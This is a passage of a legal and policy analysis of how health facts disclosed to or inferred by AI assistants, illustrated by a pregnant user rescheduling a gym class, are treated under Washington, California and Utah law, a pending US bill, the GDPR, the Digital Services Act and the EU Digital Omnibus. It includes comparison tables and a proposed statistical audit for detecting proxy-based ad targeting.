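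The judgment defines these as articles whose title or web address indicates that the reader already has a diagnosis. The word "diagnosed" need not appear, since its examples include "Navigating Life with Bipolar Disorder". It excludes general health articles, even if many of their readers have the condition discussed.

That boundary is easy to administer, but it still allows many health inferences. "Foods to avoid in pregnancy" would probably count as a general article, although its readers are far more likely than other people to be pregnant. If someone also reads about morning sickness and maternity leave, an advertiser can infer that the reader is probably pregnant, even if no title mentions a diagnosis. OpenAI's rules for placing ads have a similar weakness.

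The settlement is also a weak precedent because both sides agreed to the judgment before trial, so the court never decided whether Healthline had broken the law. Marmor and Shively (2025), in *Failure to Honor Consumer Opt-Out Requests*, point out that the complaint called the data "highly intimate" but avoided saying whether it was legally sensitive. Still, the argument would apply well to a chatbot's website. The title "Gym change during pregnancy", if sent to a tracker, reveals at least as much about the user as Healthline's advertisers learned about its readers.

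### Chatbots for mental health, and the Flo verdict

Utah's 2025 law covers only chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations, if the supplier presents them as a source of therapy or a reasonable person would believe they can help treat a mental health condition. Suppliers may not sell or share users' health information or what users type, with a few exceptions, such as sending information to a health care provider with the user's consent. They also may not use what a user types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself.

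The advertising rule goes further than most privacy laws because it restricts how a company uses data internally, even if the advertiser learns nothing. But a person who tells a general assistant about panic attacks while asking it to rearrange a meeting probably gets no protection, since nobody would take that assistant for a therapist. The state's consumer protection division enforces the law, and individuals can't sue under it.

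California's 1967 eavesdropping law forbids using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. In August 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated it by collecting data from Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancies. Flo had included Meta's code in the app, and the code sent Meta records of what users did there, including an event named for choosing the week of a pregnancy.

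The law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so a verdict for a large group of users can be expensive. Flo and Google had settled their parts of the case. Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it was considering its legal options.

The jury decided whether users had reasonably expected their communications with the app to stay confidential and whether they had agreed to Meta's involvement, so it didn't need a legal definition of health data. The same approach could apply to trackers that copy a user's conversation with a chatbot. But the law covers eavesdropping, so it would not help if the company that runs the assistant inferred a pregnancy from its own conversation with the user.

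### The bill in Congress

A bill before Congress would add a national rule. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) on 25 June, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) on 13 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill was not yet law at the end of October, when Scaturro and Zenda described federal protections as absent. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Warren and three other senators reintroduced an earlier version in December 2024, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Sanders, Wyden, Whitehouse Renew Push to Protect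 Americans' Sensitive Data* (2024).

The bill's definitions suit AI assistants well. The U.S. House draft covers health data "whether declared or inferred" and mentions pregnancy, miscarriage, and health inquiries made through prompts to an AI system.

The bill's ban covers only transfers by or to data brokers, so it is narrower than the headline *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) suggests. A company that collects conversations from its own users isn't a data broker for that data. It couldn't tell a broker that a user is pregnant in exchange for money without valid authorisation, but it could still use that information to choose an ad. The bill also might not stop it from sending the information to an advertising company that doesn't count as a broker.

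The bill would let the FTC, state attorneys general and individuals sue, and a violation could cost up to 15% of the parent company's revenue for the previous year. It would leave stronger state laws in place.

### The gym example under two state laws

The table applies the Washington and California rules to the user who is eleven weeks pregnant and wants to move her gym class. It covers the case where both laws apply to the company running the agent and she hasn't given any special consent. The legal judgements are interpretations of the laws' texts.

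| Flow | Contextual integrity | Washington | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for another class and gives no reason | Acceptable | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent puts the pregnancy in the gym's notes field | Not acceptable | Unlawful, because the booking doesn't need it | Probably unlawful, for the same reason |
| She asks the agent to tell the instructor, and it does | Acceptable | Allowed, because she requested it | Allowed |
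| The agent stores the pregnancy for later tasks | Disputed | Needs consent, unless a service she requested requires it | Depends on what she would expect |
| The company infers a pregnancy and saves it in a profile | Not acceptable | Needs consent | Probably needs consent if she wouldn't expect it |
| The company uses the pregnancy to choose an ad | Not acceptable | Needs consent | Probably needs consent, unless clear notice made it expected |
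| The agent puts the pregnancy in a calendar her employer can read | Not acceptable | Unlawful for her private agent | Probably unlawful |

The results mostly agree, which should make it easier to write legal rules into an agent. In both states, the outcome depends largely on whether the disclosure is necessary. An agent would avoid most of the violations in the table if it disclosed a health fact only when the errand requires it or the user asks.

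The gym may also have duties. Washington law counts both receiving and retaining health data as collecting it, and small businesses must comply. So if a gym finds that a member has mentioned her pregnancy in the notes field without being asked, it should delete the information or ask for her consent. California's CCPA would not apply to a small gym, even though its staff can read the same note.

### Where the law ignores the setting

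Whether HIPAA or Utah's law applies depends mainly on who runs the service. The same disclosure can be protected when a user makes it to a hospital's assistant but not when she makes it to a general one, even if she expects the same confidentiality. Under contextual integrity, both would count as conversations about her health.

Washington's law depends mainly on the type of data and makes little distinction between an instructor, an advertiser and an employer, because any of them can be a "third party". This often leads to the right result, but only because the errand doesn't require disclosing the pregnancy. If it did, the Act would allow the company to share that information whether or not the recipient's role made the transfer appropriate.

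Washington's definition of a consumer leaves another gap because it excludes people acting "in an employment context". A woman who asks her personal agent to move a gym class is protected, but if she asks an assistant supplied by her employer, the company could argue that she isn't.

The Act can also be too strict when a disclosure concerns someone other than the user. In the earlier example, a user writes, "My sister had a miscarriage. Which flowers should I send?" The exception for requested services applies only if the person the health data concerns made the request. Here the user made the request but the data concerns the sister, so if she is identifiable, the company may need her consent before it processes the sentence. Under contextual integrity, the company can use the sentence to suggest flowers but not to build a profile of the sister.

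California's purpose limitation comes closest to contextual integrity, since it depends on the relationship, the information and the recipient together. But it also depends on what people expect, and companies can influence that. If an assistant's operator announced prominently that it uses health conversations to choose ads, people would find the use less surprising, and the company could argue that it no longer needed separate consent. Under contextual integrity, an evaluator would still have to consider whether the new practice serves the purposes of healthcare. It might not, since people who stop asking about symptoms because they dislike the ads may get worse care.

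## How European law treats inferred health data

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to both hospital and consumer AI assistants. It bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has extended the ban to data from which someone could infer a fact about a person's health, but it hasn't said how strong the inference must be.

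### The ban and the rule about purposes

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include health, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. Processing includes collecting, storing, using and sharing data. Health data are personal data that relate to someone's physical or mental health and reveal something about its state. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held, under an older law, that a web page mentioning a colleague's injured foot contained health data, so a mention of a pregnancy with nausea surely counts too.

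Most of the exceptions cover matters such as medical care, employment law and research. For a consumer assistant, the realistic exception is explicit consent, which the user must give for a specific purpose and can withdraw. Companies can use ordinary data when they need it to perform a contract with the user, or when they have a "legitimate interest", meaning an aim of their own weighed against the interests of the people affected. Neither ground is among the exceptions for health data. The company behind an agent therefore can't rely on the user's errand alone, although it could in Washington.

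Purpose limitation is a separate rule that covers all personal data. A company must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. To judge compatibility, it has to consider the link between the two purposes, the context of collection (including its relationship with the person), the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards.

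A company can comply with the GDPR's restrictions on health data and still break its rule against using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. For example, the times of a user's gym classes usually aren't health data, but selling them to an insurer would be incompatible with the purpose of booking the classes.

### Three judgments on indirect revelation

In *OT* (C-184/20, August 2022), the head of a publicly funded environmental body in Lithuania had not filed a declaration of private interests. Lithuanian law required the state ethics commission to publish such declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself.

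Article 9 bans processing data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The word "concerning" could imply that the data must be linked more directly to the trait. The court rejected that distinction because it would weaken a rule meant to give strong protection. It held that publishing data that can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data.

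In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023), the court applied this reasoning to tracking. Facebook collected data on its users' visits to other websites and apps, through tools such as the "Like" button, and linked the data to their accounts. Germany's competition authority ordered it to stop doing so without consent. The court held that collecting and linking such data falls under Article 9 if it can reveal sensitive information, for instance through visits to a health website or an order placed there.

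The court added that it doesn't matter whether the revealed information is correct, or whether the company was trying to obtain it. The point about correctness agrees with how contextual integrity treats false claims. The court also said that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without consent.

*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, October 2024) concerned a German pharmacist who used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies could sell. A rival pharmacist sued because customers weren't asked to consent to the use of their health data. Each order contained a name, a delivery address and the details of the medicine.

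The court held that the order details were health data, disagreeing with its adviser, Advocate General Szpunar. He had argued that any conclusion about the buyer's health is hypothetical, because someone may buy a painkiller for a relative or to keep at home. The court reasoned that an order links a person to a medicine and its uses, and that it was enough for the medicine to be meant for the customer "with a certain degree of probability". If it was meant for somebody else, the order might reveal information about that person's health.

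### Uncertain inferences, and inferences nobody draws

The court gave no figure for that degree of probability. In the earlier invented example, the chance of pregnancy was 23% after the question about soft cheese and 82% after the request for a gentler gym class. Under a "more likely than not" test, neither request alone would be health data, but the two together would be. The company would acquire health data when the second request arrived, without having collected anything that looks medical. If any rise in probability were enough, a user's age and sex would be health data too.

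The judgments involve simpler deductions, since a medicine has known uses and most people could draw the conclusion without statistics. This is a reason to doubt that the court would treat the cheese question the same way, although its reasoning does not rule that out.

It is also unclear whether Article 9 applies if nobody draws the inference. The Lithuanian commission didn't need to work out anyone's orientation, but the court still applied Article 9 because readers could. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, had taken a narrower view in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. Under these, holding data that could support a sensitive inference doesn't trigger Article 9 if the company draws no such inference and takes measures to prevent one. The guidelines predate all three judgments and are harder to rely on now that the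 company's aim doesn't matter.

A language model can draw so many inferences that a test based only on what is possible to infer would cover nearly everything an assistant stores. A sensible test, though no judgment has adopted it, would depend on what a particular use of the data is reasonably likely to reveal, and to whom. An agent that answers the cheese question without storing it would then fall outside Article 9, while one that keeps the question in a searchable history next to the gym request might not.

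The Meta judgment also means that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. An agent's memory of a year of someone's chats almost certainly contains a health fact. A company could reply that its software can separate the two kinds of data, but it would then have to find the health facts reliably, which is the labelling problem again.

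Britain kept Article 9 in its law after leaving the EU. In January 2026 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a report on AI agents. The risks it lists include unintended inference of special-category data and purposes set so broadly that they allow open-ended tasks. The second risk is perhaps more basic, because almost any later use would look compatible with a purpose such as "helping with daily life".

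### The ban on sensitive ad targeting

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, adds a stricter rule for advertising. Article 26(3) forbids online platforms to show people ads based on profiling that uses special-category data, even with their explicit consent.

A chatbot may fall outside the rule because Article 26 covers only online platforms. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. Facebook does this, but ChatGPT doesn't disseminate a private conversation to the public. Treating ChatGPT's web search as a search engine wouldn't bring it under the rule either. A chatbot's public gallery or feed could count as a platform, and so could an assistant inside a social network. If Meta used Europeans' conversations with its assistant to choose ads on Instagram, the rule would apply to those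 ads.

The gap is hard to justify because a user who confides in a chatbot may get weaker protection than one who posts about her pregnancy to an audience she has chosen. The chatbot user may have to rely on Article 9, whose protection she can waive by consenting.

The rule also depends on profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person. Calling an ad contextual doesn't determine whether it involves profiling. Showing an ad for running shoes below a question about running shoes hardly evaluates anyone. But if the software processes "I'm eleven weeks pregnant" and selects an ad for prenatal yoga, it has used a personal fact to predict what this user wants, even without looking at her history.

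OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. This avoids the clearest problem, but a contextual ad can still use a health fact from the current conversation. That use requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, and explicit consent is the only plausible one.

### How an auditor could find targeting by proxy

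The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors confirmed that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories from a list. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data. TikTok's auditors tested whether the software blocked ads that used forbidden keywords.

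None of these checks can detect a proxy. An ad system can use no forbidden category or keyword and still learn to show glucose monitors to people who organise diabetes bake sales. Since Article 26(3) uses the definition of sensitive data in Article 9, the three judgments suggest that targeting ads by some proxies is illegal, and therefore that the auditors did not test for everything the law prohibits.

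LinkedIn let advertisers target members of particular LinkedIn groups, and group membership can be a proxy for someone's politics or health. Campaigners complained, the European Commission asked LinkedIn for information in March 2024, and LinkedIn withdrew the option in the EU that June. Outsiders could easily find this proxy because it appeared in the menu that advertisers use. Correlations inside a learning system are harder to find because no menu lists them.

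Solarova and colleagues propose simulating users and observing what the algorithm does. To find a pregnancy proxy, an auditor could adapt the paired-account test suggested earlier for ChatGPT so that no account mentions a pregnancy. Before the neutral conversation, the auditor would use one group of accounts to ask about soft cheese and gentle exercise, and the other to ask equally ordinary questions that don't suggest a pregnancy.

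The number of ads needed in each group depends on the shares p₁ and p₂ of pregnancy-related ads that the auditor wants to tell apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly:

> n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the shares were 2% and 4%, the auditor would need about 1,140 ads per group. At the ad rate Lurie and colleagues found in ChatGPT, this would take about 40,000 conversations per group, which is expensive but possible. The true number would be higher because ads shown to the same account aren't independent.

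A difference would show that behaviour linked to pregnancy affects the ads, but not which signal caused it. Auditors with access to the platform's systems could remove signals one at a time and repeat the test. They shouldn't rely on the platform's own explanations. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok told accounts they were seeing certain videos because they had "commented on similar videos", even though those accounts had never commented on anything.

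### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, published on 19 November 2025, proposes loosening some of these rules as part of changes to the GDPR and several other laws. The main argument for it is cost savings, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* initially estimates at €1 billion or more a year.

A draft that leaked earlier that month addressed the central issue in the three judgments. It would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would probably have excluded a pregnancy deduced from groceries. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal. Brandstätter (2025), in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, reported that the published version left the definition unchanged. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, however, describes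 a change of this kind as part of the proposal.

The published text instead proposed two changes for AI. Article 88c would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop and operate AI. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remains in AI systems and their training data. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, companies could keep using that data if removing it took disproportionate effort.

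One argument for the second change is practical. Text from the web contains many passing remarks about people's illnesses, and a developer cannot find them all or ask everyone for explicit consent. A strict reading of Article 9 could make most large training sets unlawful. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both changes and objected in June that the member states were dismantling the reform.

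That complaint was fair for much of the year. In March, the campaign group EDRi welcomed the removal of several other changes from an early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In a second draft, dated 15 April, the Council rejected Article 88c outright, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position the Council announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) brings the AI rule back as Article 88bis.

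KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a Council position that would allow health data in training data only if they were there incidentally. Companies could not collect them on purpose and would have to delete any they found. Where deletion is technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The privacy group noyb calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". Its *AI* argues that Article 88bis would make nearly any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", and that the safeguards merely repeat duties companies already have. One safeguard is the right to object, which ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes as largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data. KIberblick interprets the rule as less permissive, because legitimate interest still requires a company to weigh its aims against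 people's interests.

noyb's warning about health data goes too far. Legitimate interest doesn't lift the ban in Article 9, and the exception for residual data wouldn't cover an ad chosen because a user said she was pregnant. Training on chats is a harder case, because people ask chatbots about their health so often that a company can hardly call the health facts in those chats incidental. The duty to delete also depends on what counts as health data, so developers would still need to know whether to remove the question about cheese.

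According to KIberblick, two other parts of the Council's text affect trackers. The first would let websites measure their own audience without consent, but only anonymously and without sharing the data. A chatbot that sends conversation titles to an advertising company would still need consent. Under the second, coded data would no longer count as personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. This shouldn't exempt hashed email addresses, because recipients can often match them to their own users.

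Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Some of the opposition had motives other than more privacy. Germany wanted the effects assessed first and, according to KIberblick, trade secrets better protected. It had also proposed exempting some businesses from the GDPR altogether, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

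None of this was law in early December 2026, so Article 9 still applied unchanged. Ströbele Romero reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants real deregulation. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, before it can start negotiating with the Council.

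### The gym example under Article 9

The table applies the current GDPR to the pregnant user's errand. It assumes she has given no consent beyond her request. The legal judgements are interpretations.

| Flow | Contextual integrity | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for another class and gives no reason | Acceptable | The message is lawful |
| The agent puts the pregnancy in the gym's notes field | Not acceptable | Unlawful, because she hasn't agreed and the booking doesn't need it |
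| She asks the agent to tell the instructor, and it does | Acceptable | Lawful if her instruction counts as explicit consent |
| The agent stores the pregnancy for later tasks | Disputed | Needs explicit consent for a stated purpose |
| The company infers a pregnancy and saves it in a profile | Not acceptable | Needs explicit consent, even if the guess is wrong |
| The company uses the pregnancy to choose an ad | Not acceptable | Needs explicit consent, which wouldn't help on an online platform |
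| The agent puts the pregnancy in a calendar her employer can read | Not acceptable | Unlawful without explicit consent |

In the first row, the message to the gym contains no health data, but the company has already processed data about her pregnancy by reading her request, and Article 9 has no exception for that. Volunteering the fact isn't obviously the same as giving explicit consent. Contextual integrity allows the processing because she told the agent in order to get help.

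Companies can ask every new user for explicit consent to handle health data, but a single broad consent may not be specific enough to be valid. Even if it is valid, it doesn't distinguish between the clinic, the gym and the ad system. If a user later asks her agent to book an antenatal check, the clinic can rely on the exception for medical care. The company that carries her message to the clinic still needs her consent, although hardly anyone would find the transfer inappropriate.

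Consent can also make a bad flow lawful. If she clicks "I agree" to health-based ads in a chatbot, Article 9 no longer prohibits them, even though they serve her no better than before. The GDPR also requires a company to use no more data than its purpose needs. Together with purpose limitation, this rule distinguishes the notes field from the clinic's form. Developers in Europe would therefore benefit from storing the purpose of each health fact with the fact, because an agent can't tell from "user consented to health data" alone which of the two forms may include the pregnancy.
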